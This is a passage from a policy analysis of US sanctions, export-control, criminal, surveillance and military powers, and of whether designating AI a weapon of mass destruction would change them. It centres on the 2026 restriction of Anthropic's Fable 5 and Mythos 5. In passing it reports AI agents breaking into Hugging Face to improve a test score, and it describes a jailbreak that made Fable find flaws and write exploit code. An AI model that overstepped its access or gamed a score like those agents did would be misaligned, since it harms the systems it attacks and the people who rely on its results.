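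|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The president signs an order or proclamation, publishes it and sends it to Congress. To use IEEPA, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Clinton signed Executive Order 12938 on 14 November 1994. It concerned the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the means of delivering them |
| Choice of statute | The president names the laws the government will use | Clinton named IEEPA, among others |
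| Use | Agencies write rules and choose targets | In June 2005 George W. Bush added Executive Order 13382, which freezes the property of proliferators and their supporters |
| Reports | The president reports to Congress every six months | More than 60 reports have fallen due |
| Renewal | The emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice in the 90 days before the anniversary | Trump gave notice on 5 November 2025 |
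| End | The president ends the emergency or lets it lapse, or Congress passes a joint resolution | Every president since Clinton has kept it going |

Congress has little control over the last step. The president can veto a joint resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

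Emergencies therefore tend to last for decades. The one over Iran dates from 1979. Trump renewed it on 3 November 2026 in a notice of a few sentences, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (Federal Register, 2026), on the ground that relations "have not yet normalized". *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar renewal that September. Occasionally an emergency ends, as the one over Hong Kong did in July 2026, when the government let it lapse after six years, according to *Gobierno de EEUU pone fin a su estado de emergencia* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

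The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Proliferation of Weapons* (2025) extended the WMD emergency to 14 November 2026 and is the most recent renewal that is easy to find. Another notice was due by that date, and there is no obvious public record of one, but it would be surprising if Trump had let this emergency lapse while renewing the one over Iran.

### Would AI fit the WMD orders?

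Sanctions are one area where the president controls the definition of a WMD. Congress wrote the four statutory definitions, but Clinton wrote the one in Executive Order 12938, and any president can amend it. Presidents have already widened this emergency once, when Clinton's order replaced a 1990 emergency that covered only chemical and biological weapons (Brennan Center, *Declared Emergencies Under NEA*, 2026).

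Executive Order 13382 already covers some dangers from AI without amendment. It applies to foreigners who materially contribute to the spread of WMD or give proliferators technological support. If a foreign AI company trained a model to help North Korea make biological weapons, officials would only have to claim that the model helps make such weapons for the Treasury to be able to freeze the company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.

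The orders don't fit an attack by AI agents on a power grid, since no nuclear, biological or chemical weapon is involved. Executive Order 13694, in which Barack Obama declared a separate emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, fits better. It lets the Treasury freeze the property of foreigners behind serious attacks on critical infrastructure or the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Stolen model weights would probably count as trade secrets. Trump amended the order in 2025 but left it in force.

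A president could add frontier AI to the WMD orders, but the effect might be much larger than intended. Executive Order 13382 counts efforts to develop or possess a WMD as proliferation. If frontier models were WMD, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, would be a proliferator for doing roughly what Anthropic does, and so would any laboratory in France or Japan that developed such models. The Treasury would still choose its targets one at a time, but foreign developers, and the banks and cloud providers that served them, would not know whether they would be sanctioned too.

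Trump's fentanyl order didn't amend either WMD order. According to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026), the White House renewed the separate emergency over drug trafficking in December 2026, a year after the fentanyl designation, so officials evidently still found it useful.

The simplest option for AI would be to declare a new emergency over foreign theft or misuse of frontier models, because this would avoid the argument over whether software is a weapon. Declaring an emergency is not hard. In August 2026, for example, Trump declared one over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House.

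### What IEEPA can't do

IEEPA applies only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad and the property or transaction that the government blocks involves a foreign interest. A president could use it against a Russian gang that stole a model. It would be of little use against an American who planned an attack with an American chatbot, or against agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, because those agents belonged to an American company and had no foreign group behind them.

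A second limit is the Berman Amendment, a 1988 exemption that stops presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress later extended the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". When Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because the videos people shared on the app were informational materials.

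Weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download have a decent claim to the same protection. The government could answer that people run weights rather than read or watch them, and that a running model can hack computers. No court seems to have decided the question. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a customer who sued over the June 2026 restrictions argued that Anthropic's models and their answers are informational materials too.

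A WMD policy might offer a way around the exemption, which doesn't protect certain exports that the government already controls to stop the spread of weapons. If the Commerce Department first put some model weights under such a control, the president could argue that IEEPA reached them too. That argument might fail because the wording refers to an older export law that Congress largely replaced in 2018. The president would also need an actual export control, not just a speech or a label.

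Even a clear legal victory would achieve little once the weights were public. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards, and that the government may have no way to undo the release.

The third limit is that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The Supreme Court held this by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), after Trump had used the act to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority did not accept that this includes taxing them. The ruling doesn't affect the powers to freeze assets and prohibit transactions, so a president could still ban dealings with a foreign AI laboratory under IEEPA but couldn't put a duty on its services. The case also suggests that courts may not read a large new power over AI into old,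 general wording.

### Controls on what the buyer will do

The Commerce Department controls exports of listed sensitive goods, but its rules also cover unlisted goods if the buyer plans to use them for certain dangerous purposes. An American company can usually sell an ordinary laptop to a foreign laboratory without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the laboratory will use the laptop to design a nerve agent. The same rule applies to nuclear weapons, biological weapons and certain missiles. A seller that is aware of a high probability of such use is treated as knowing about it.

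A related rule on services bars Americans from knowingly supporting foreign WMD work without a licence, even if they export nothing. An AI company that knew a customer abroad was using its chatbot to develop a biological weapon would probably break this rule by continuing to serve the customer. The rule treats AI as an aid to weapons-making, so it already gives legal force to the enabling claim. Its weakness is that it covers only knowing support, and a company with hundreds of millions of users won't know what most of them are doing.

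In May 2025 the Commerce Department applied these rules to the chips that train AI. It warned that companies may need a licence to sell advanced chips, or rent out computers that contain them, if they know the chips will be used to train a model for WMD or military-intelligence purposes on behalf of a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The department created no new category, but it told chip sellers and cloud companies that training a model can itself be a step towards a weapon.

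The department announced at the same time that it was abandoning a much broader rule. The Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule," issued in January 2025, had put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not weights that anyone could download. The Harvard Law Review essay says that Trump's officials rescinded the rule in May 2025. But *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes only a policy of not enforcing it. If Mayer Brown is right, a later administration might be able to revive the rule quickly. In either case, by June 2026 the government had no working rule on exporting AI models.

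### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations that defend computer systems. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted in Axios, who said the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon and forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, other than permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

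Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would comply. Americans therefore lost access to a product because of a rule about foreigners, although Congress has never given the Commerce Department a general power to take products away from Americans.

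The dispute was about a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found for Fable. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said this one gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". That comes close to declaring AI a weapon, though Sacks wasn't the president and didn't mention mass destruction.

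*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, makes the jailbreak sound much less frightening. The method got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all those it tested could write the demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but its claims are specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government hasn't published a rebuttal.

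Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models were available again the next day.

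By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

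The government can still use this power. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was discussing what would happen to a company that stayed out of the government's voluntary testing scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter, as they would a licence application, and said they didn't have to.

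### Did Anthropic export anything?

For authority, Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 export law on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein notes that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

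The regulation is a poor match for the letter. It covers military spies in a short list of countries, while the letter also covered ordinary uses of Fable by foreigners, such as getting help with a spreadsheet. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that officials had used a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a model that the American and British governments had reviewed before its launch.

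It is also doubtful that a foreigner who types a question into Fable has received an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and the user gets only an answer. The regulations treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but they require a "release" of the technology. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

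The government could cite distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access gives them some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this well. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners don't cover finished programs.

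Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that treats the model's answer as the export, rather than the model itself. If Fable gave a foreigner information needed to build something the government controls, that answer might be controlled technology. This theory would suit a WMD policy well, since a recipe for a nerve agent is much easier to call dangerous than a chatbot is. But it can't easily justify banning all answers to all foreigners, and it's unclear who the exporter would be. Just Security notes that the regulations define the exporter as the person who decides to send the item abroad, who could be the company or the user who wrote the prompt.

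On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about remote access. The government's case is much stronger for the weights themselves, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees can handle directly. A court may never rule on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so a company has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

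The Commerce Department can also send an "is informed" letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. If the next alarming jailbreak concerned biological viruses rather than software flaws, officials could send such a letter without any presidential statement. A statement might help them show that the risk was serious, but it would still be unclear whether access is an export.

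The episode hurt the United States as well as Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to trace every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Lawfare reported that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". A president who declared frontier AI a WMD would give foreign customers a more lasting reason to buy from companies outside the United States.

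### The supply-chain-risk label

Three months before the letter, the Defense Department had penalised Anthropic for nearly the opposite fault. The company's contract restricted how the military could use its models, and Anthropic refused to change it to allow "all lawful use" because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a procurement-law label for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on government systems.

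A supply-chain designation uses the government's power as a customer. It can keep a company out of defence contracts and puts pressure on other contractors to drop the company's products, but it doesn't stop the public from using them. The June letter had little effect on government contracts but cut off everyone's access to the models. Both measures hurt Anthropic quickly, and neither required a new law, a national emergency or any claim about mass destruction.

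Rozenshtein called the supply-chain label "legally dubious", though he found the export letter at least plausible on its face. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by May some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The push for wider use makes it hard to believe that the company is a danger to government systems.

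A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* says a federal judge found that one of the government's actions, apparently this label, was probably illegal retaliation for protected speech. If a president designated one company's models as WMDs soon after a public quarrel with it, the company could also argue that this was retaliation, and officials would need evidence that its models were more dangerous than its competitors'.

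## Prosecution, surveillance and troops inside the United States

Sanctions and export controls mostly work against foreigners. To stop someone in the United States who is planning an attack, the government would rely on criminal law, surveillance or, in an extreme case, soldiers. Congress has granted powers of all three kinds for dealing with weapons of mass destruction, but it also set conditions for using them, and a president can't meet any of those conditions just by calling AI a WMD.

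### Using, threatening or attempting to use a WMD

Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes using a WMD, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one, with any prison term up to life. A court can impose the death penalty if somebody dies. A man who buys laboratory equipment and asks a chatbot how to grow a deadly virus could face life in prison before he has grown anything, if prosecutors could prove he was seriously trying to use it. The chatbot company's servers would probably hold his questions, which prosecutors might use as evidence.

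A presidential label would add nothing to that case, since the virus already counts as a WMD. It also wouldn't help against attackers who cut off power to hospitals, because the judge would have to apply Congress's definition of a WMD, which that attack doesn't meet.

But prosecutors can seek the heaviest penalties for such an attack without the WMD law. Section 2332b covers terrorism that crosses national borders. If a gang abroad used AI agents to shut down American hospitals and patients died, prosecutors could argue that the gang had killed people in the United States through conduct both here and overseas. According to the text on govinfo, the maximum penalty for a killing under that section is death, the same as for using a WMD. Section 2332b wouldn't cover an attack entirely inside the country, but the ordinary laws on murder, hacking and damage to energy facilities would.

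### Helping with someone else's attack

Section 2339A makes it a crime to give "material support" while knowing or intending that someone will use it for any of a long list of offences. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if anyone dies. Support includes any service, expressly including expert advice based on scientific or technical knowledge. A virologist who knowingly coached the man in Ohio would be guilty.

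An AI company could also be guilty, in principle. Access to a chatbot is a service, and the Congressional Research Service explains that "whoever" in this law usually includes companies. But prosecutors would have to show that the company knew or intended that its help would go towards the attack, so merely failing to notice a dangerous customer wouldn't be enough.

Del Terzo and Dunne think the fentanyl designation could make material-support cases easier, but only if courts first accept that drug trafficking violates section 2332a. Prosecutors could often avoid that argument in AI cases because the material-support law already covers help with destroying an energy facility and with the more damaging kinds of computer attack. Someone who knowingly rents servers to people attacking a power grid therefore risks prosecution whether or not AI is a WMD.

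Taking part in the WMD programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism is a separate crime, and the U.S. Code also uses the section 2332a definition for it. An American engineer who helped such a state build a virus-designing model could be prosecuted for this crime, because the state's aim would be a biological weapon. An engineer who helped the same state build a general-purpose chatbot would probably be breaking sanctions law instead.

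### When a chatbot gives dangerous answers

Section 842(p) of title 18 is the federal law that comes closest to regulating what a chatbot tells people. Congress added it in 1999 out of concern about bomb-making manuals on the internet. It forbids anyone to teach or distribute information about how to make or use a WMD if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or know that the particular person receiving it intends to use it for one.

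Suppose a commercial chatbot gives the man in Ohio detailed and correct instructions for making a biological weapon. The offence requires information about making such a weapon, so that part is easy to prove. The chatbot can't commit a crime because it isn't a person, but the company runs it and sends its answers to customers. An abridged version of the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* notes that courts have treated electronic distribution as "distribution" in other contexts, and that Congress was mainly thinking about the internet when it debated this law.

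The prosecution would probably fail because the company lacked the required state of mind. The company doesn't want an epidemic, and it has never heard of this man. Its managers may know that a few of its hundreds of millions of users are probably planning something terrible, but the second situation requires knowledge about the person who got the answer. Carelessness isn't enough either, even if the company skipped its safety tests to beat a competitor to market.

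The case changes if the company's monitoring software flags the man's account and an employee reads a message in which he describes releasing the virus at an airport. If the company leaves the account open and the chatbot keeps coaching him, prosecutors could argue that it now knows what he intends. This gives companies a reason not to look at dangerous conversations, since a company that never looks is less likely to learn anything incriminating. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

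A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is further from the offence, because they don't know who will use the model. The first situation could still apply if the developer wanted someone to carry out an attack, but hardly any developers do.

A presidential statement wouldn't change these results. Section 842(p), as printed on govinfo, uses the definition of a WMD in section 2332a, and the president can't remove the requirement of intent or knowledge. Even if AI did count as a WMD, the law would cover teaching people to make or use it but punish only teachers who intended, or knew of, a violent crime, so ordinary computer science lectures would remain legal.

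The intent requirement exists partly because of free speech. The First Amendment generally protects the publication of facts, including dangerous ones, and much of what a bomb-maker needs is in chemistry textbooks. According to the Department of Justice report, Congress asked the department in 1996 to study bomb-making information, including how far the First Amendment protects it. The proposed law took three Congresses to pass, partly because of free speech concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. The department's finding that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available helped it pass.

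An AI company's defender would argue that a chatbot's answer deserves the same protection as a library book. The defender would add that if prosecutors could punish answers that happened to help a killer, companies would make their models refuse ordinary questions from biology students. A prosecutor could reply that a chatbot is more like a private tutor, because it answers one person's questions, corrects his mistakes and tells him what to try next, which no book does.

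Both points are reasonable, and courts haven't settled whether a model's output is the company's speech. But the free-speech objection is weak against the current section 842(p), because someone who knowingly coaches a murderer has little free-speech protection. The objection would be much stronger against a new law that punished companies for careless answers, which is the law a president worried about chatbots would probably want.

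### Taking property

Civil forfeiture lets the government permanently take property linked to a crime, even if it never convicts anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* explains that the property is formally the defendant. The government only has to show that its case is more likely right than wrong.

Section 981(a)(1)(G) is an especially harsh version for terrorism. It lets the government take all the assets of anyone planning or committing a "federal crime of terrorism" against the United States or its people, including a house or a bank account that had nothing to do with the attack. It also covers property used to commit such a crime, which could include servers in a data centre. A cloud company that had rented out those servers without knowing about the crime could file a claim to contest the confiscation, under a provision that PolicyRisk reproduces.

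Del Terzo and Dunne thought the fentanyl designation might let the government permanently confiscate dealers' assets, which it would do under this provision. They argue that it could do so if dealing fentanyl counted as using a WMD, which is one of the listed crimes of terrorism.

Their argument leaves out half of the definition. The text on govinfo also requires that the crime be meant to influence the government through threats or pressure, or to retaliate for something it did. Most drug dealers and hackers, including gangs that lock up a hospital's computers for ransom, are trying to make money. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a test score. A president calling fentanyl or AI a WMD would not give any of them a political motive.

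The label is mostly unnecessary against attackers who do want to coerce the government, because serious computer attacks are already on the list. Section 842(p) is not on the list. A company that violated it by knowingly giving a terrorist dangerous answers could lose the proceeds of that crime under a different part of the forfeiture law, but if nothing else tied the company to the attack, the proceeds might be only the terrorist's subscription fees.

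### Spying on a foreign AI laboratory

Under the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), as later amended, the government usually has to persuade a special court that a wiretap's target is a "foreign power" or an "agent of a foreign power". The act's definition of a foreign power covers governments as well as any group that engages in the international proliferation of WMD and isn't substantially made up of "United States persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

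A foreigner who engages in WMD proliferation, or prepares for it, counts as an agent of a foreign power even if no government or group is behind him. To treat a US citizen as an agent, the government needs other grounds, such as spying, sabotage or terrorism on behalf of a foreign power.

Building frontier models wouldn't by itself make DeepSeek a WMD proliferator under this act, because a model doesn't meet the act's definition of a WMD. If DeepSeek knowingly helped a foreign government make nerve gas, the court could treat that help as aiding proliferation, but the WMD would be the gas, and the president's statement about AI would be irrelevant.

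The government has easier routes. Any entity that a foreign government directs and controls is a foreign power, whatever it makes, so a state-run AI laboratory would already qualify. A private laboratory that is only on good terms with its government might not. But if it sent someone to steal model weights from an American company for a foreign intelligence service, that person could qualify as a spy.

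The Attorney General can approve some surveillance without a court order when it is aimed only at communications among foreign governments and certain closely related groups. Congress left WMD proliferators out of that exception, so surveillance of them inside the country still needs court approval or another exception.

Abroad, Section 702 of the same act has been the more important power. It lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners who appear to be outside the United States. The government doesn't have to show that each target is a spy or a proliferator, but it must be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information about a foreign power or territory that bears on American national defence. The plans of a leading Chinese AI laboratory could easily fit that description, so the government would hardly need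 a WMD label to read the engineers' emails.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance didn't stop. The FISA court had approved a year of collection in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, and the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* gives March 2027 as the expiry date. Each approval sets the scope of collection for its year, so a president who wanted a new approval specifically for AI would probably need Congress to restore the law first.

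In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to do that. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senator Warner and Representative Jim Himes were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived. Their opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. An alarming presidential statement about AI could give supporters of renewal another argument.

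If Congress wanted to make AI a surveillance target in its own right, it could add the theft of frontier models to the definition of foreign intelligence, as it did with drugs in 2024. That would be narrower than calling AI a WMD and, unlike the label, would change the law. Meanwhile, the president can tell the agencies to make foreign AI laboratories a higher priority within their existing powers.

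### When soldiers can help

The Posse Comitatus Act generally stops the military from enforcing the law at home. Section 282 of title 10 is an exception for emergencies involving a WMD. Such exceptions became more valuable to the White House after the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Illinois*. Mirasola notes that troop deployments in Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland ended after that order.

First, the Attorney General must ask for help in enforcing the federal laws on biological weapons, chemical weapons or WMD. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense must then agree that there is an emergency, and the Secretary must find that helping won't harm military readiness. The president has no formal role in this under the U.S. Code, but both officials work for the president and would rarely refuse.

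A situation counts as an emergency under Section 282 only if it meets all five of the statute's tests. The table applies them to ordinary fentanyl dealing, using Mirasola's assessment, and to two hypothetical attacks so large that civilian experts can't keep up.

| Test | Fentanyl dealing | AI agents cut power to hospitals | AI agents release gas from a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it involve a WMD? | No | No | Probably, the gas |
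| Is it a serious threat to US interests? | Arguably, and courts would probably defer | Yes | Yes |
| Are civilian experts not readily available to counter the immediate threat? | No, they are available | Yes | Yes |
| Are the military's special skills "necessary and critical"? | No | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Without military help, would enforcement of the three weapons laws suffer seriously? | No | No, the attack breaks none of them | Plausibly |

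Mirasola also argues that even if fentanyl were a WMD, section 282 requires an immediate threat that civilians can't handle. Police officers and drug agents know how to stop a truck or open a package. The immediate danger from fentanyl comes when somebody takes it, and he mocks the idea that agents need a battalion to help them hold that person back.

He is convincing about ordinary drug dealing, but most of his points don't apply to AI. If thousands of agents were attacking hospitals at once, the danger would be immediate. Civilian security teams might be hopelessly outnumbered, and the military's Cyber Command might have skills and tools that nobody else could supply in time. The attack would meet the tests that fentanyl dealing clearly fails, but it still would not qualify for military help because it doesn't involve a WMD or break any of the three weapons laws.

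A presidential designation wouldn't fix this. Courts might accept the government's word that a threat is serious, which is largely a matter of judgement, but they would have much less reason to accept its word on what a statute means. The government's best argument would be that section 282 doesn't define a WMD and that the president may fill the gap. But that would satisfy only the first test. The government would still have to find a violation of one of the weapons laws, which have their own definitions.

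The chemical plant is probably the case where section 282 comes closest to letting soldiers shut down an AI, because the gas probably is a WMD. The section lets the military use equipment to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon "or elements of the weapon". Teams in protective suits could certainly deal with the gas. If the AI agents controlling the valves were running in a data centre, officials might call them an element of the weapon and send military specialists to shut them down.

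Soldiers would have less freedom to act as police. Section 282 requires the two departments to write joint regulations, which normally can't let soldiers make arrests, take a direct part in searches for evidence or gather intelligence for law enforcement. There is an exception when the action is necessary to protect life immediately, civilian officers are "not capable" of taking it, and the law otherwise allows it. Mirasola reads "not capable" to mean incapable rather than just unavailable. An overwhelmed FBI would help meet the third test in the table, but on Mirasola's reading it wouldn't allow soldiers to make arrests, because FBI agents would still know how to make them.

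Mirasola also found no sign that the departments had ever issued the regulations. If they haven't, a president who expected an AI emergency could order them to start writing them, which would be more useful than a designation.

Del Terzo and Dunne mention another law, section 2332e of title 18, under which the Attorney General may ask the Pentagon for help in a WMD emergency. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Requests for military assistance to enforce prohibition in certain emergencies*, allows these requests only under section 282, which it cites by its old number, 382. Section 2332e is therefore not a separate route, and all of section 282's conditions still apply.

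The government has other options in an AI emergency that don't depend on whether AI is a WMD. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the military's role in law enforcement, so it doesn't obviously stop military engineers from helping a hospital restore its computers. Section 282 also doesn't limit any powers to use the military that existed before September 1996, including those in the Insurrection Act, which a president can use against rebellion and some kinds of serious disorder.

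### The Homeland Security office

The Department of Homeland Security has had its own Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Congress wrote into law in 2018. Its job is to help the country detect and prevent attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Its work includes supplying radiation detectors and running a programme that samples city air for dangerous germs.

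In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed to dissolve the office and divide its work among other parts of the department. A president who wanted to give it responsibility for AI would have to keep it open, or give the job to whichever agencies took over its staff, and then persuade Congress to pay for the extra work.

Congress wouldn't have to change the office's mandate to let it study how AI could help people make a WMD. The office prepared the department's report on AI and CBRN threats after Biden's 2023 order told the department to look into the danger. The report covered chemical and biological weapons, which were already the office's job, and AI as a new way of making them.

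Cyberattacks by AI agents are harder to fit into that mandate, because they needn't involve any of the four kinds of material. A separate agency within Homeland Security, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, already helps power companies, waterworks and hospitals defend their computers. A president could simply tell that agency to prepare for AI attacks on infrastructure.

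## Military force abroad, deterrence and treaties

A president who calls something a WMD has much more freedom to act abroad than at home. Congress's definitions limit what the president can do domestically, but decisions to use force don't depend on them. Since 2002, claims about WMD have helped to justify an invasion of Iraq and two missile attacks on Syria.

### Iraq

In 2002 George W. Bush argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Congress authorised him to use force that October, and American troops invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

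The authorisation allowed Bush to go to war but didn't require it. He could have let the UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 finish their work, and no court would have ordered him to invade. Holding back was harder politically, because his officials had spent months telling the public that the danger was urgent. Bush still won re-election in 2004 despite the false claim, but it made it harder for later leaders to win support for military action. When David Cameron asked the British Parliament to support strikes on Syria in August 2013, he admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote.

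The United States based its legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 on UN Security Council resolutions, not on a general right to attack countries with WMD. The Council had ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991, and the United States argued that Iraq's failure to comply revived the Council's earlier permission to use force. Many governments and international lawyers rejected this argument. It would be even weaker against a foreign AI laboratory, because the Council has never ordered any country to give up its AI models.

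A president who accused a foreign laboratory of building a dangerous model would also struggle to prove it. Inspectors in Iraq could look for factories, shells and traces of chemicals, but model weights fit on a few portable drives, and an inspector who found them would still have to test what the model could do. The public would mostly have to trust the intelligence agencies, as it did in 2003.

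### Obama's red line

In August 2012, when a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons, Barack Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line and would change his calculus. He didn't say what he would do, but many people took this as a threat to attack.

A year later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429. Obama decided to strike, then announced he would first ask Congress for approval, though he insisted he didn't need it. He seemed likely to lose the vote, but before either house held one, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the summer of 2014 ships had carried away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

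Obama's remark about Syria's chemical weapons did not legally oblige him to attack, but it made doing nothing very awkward. His defenders point out that the deal to remove them eliminated far more chemicals than missiles could safely have destroyed. His critics answer that Syria kept some of its capability and used sarin again in 2017. Both are right, so people still disagree about whether he backed down.

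James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explained how a public threat can bind a leader who has no legal duty to carry it out. Voters may punish a leader who makes a threat and then retreats. This gives leaders a reason not to bluff in public, so foreign governments have a reason to believe public threats.

Michael Tomz tested part of this theory in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked Americans to judge a president's handling of an imaginary invasion of one country by another. Some read that the president had stayed out, while others read that the president had threatened to use the military and then done nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group.

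In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders in real crises usually keep their threats vague, and that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches earlier words. The Syrian case gives their argument some support. Polls in 2013 showed that more Americans opposed air strikes than favored them, so Obama would probably also have lost support if he had attacked.

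A president who only said that AI is a WMD would not be making a threat, but listeners might infer one, as they did from Obama's "red line" remark about Syria's chemical weapons, which threatened nothing specific. The danger is greater if the president names a consequence, as in the "AI theft force" criterion on Metaculus. If the president threatened to use force against anyone who stole American AI, then after the next theft the president would have to either attack someone for copying a file or explain why not.

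### The legal opinion on the Syria strikes

In April 2018, after another chemical attack near Damascus, Trump ordered missile strikes on three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. In *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explained why he hadn't needed approval from Congress. The office considered whether he could reasonably find that the strikes served important national interests, and whether the likely fighting was large enough to be a war in the constitutional sense.

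The lawyers accepted three national interests: keeping the region stable, preventing a worse humanitarian disaster, and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. They knew of no president before Trump who had used the third to justify force under American law. They accepted it partly because presidents had been declaring the spread of chemical weapons a national emergency for nearly thirty years. Earlier presidential declarations about WMD thus helped to justify an attack. Government lawyers could later cite a president's designation of AI as a WMD in the same way.

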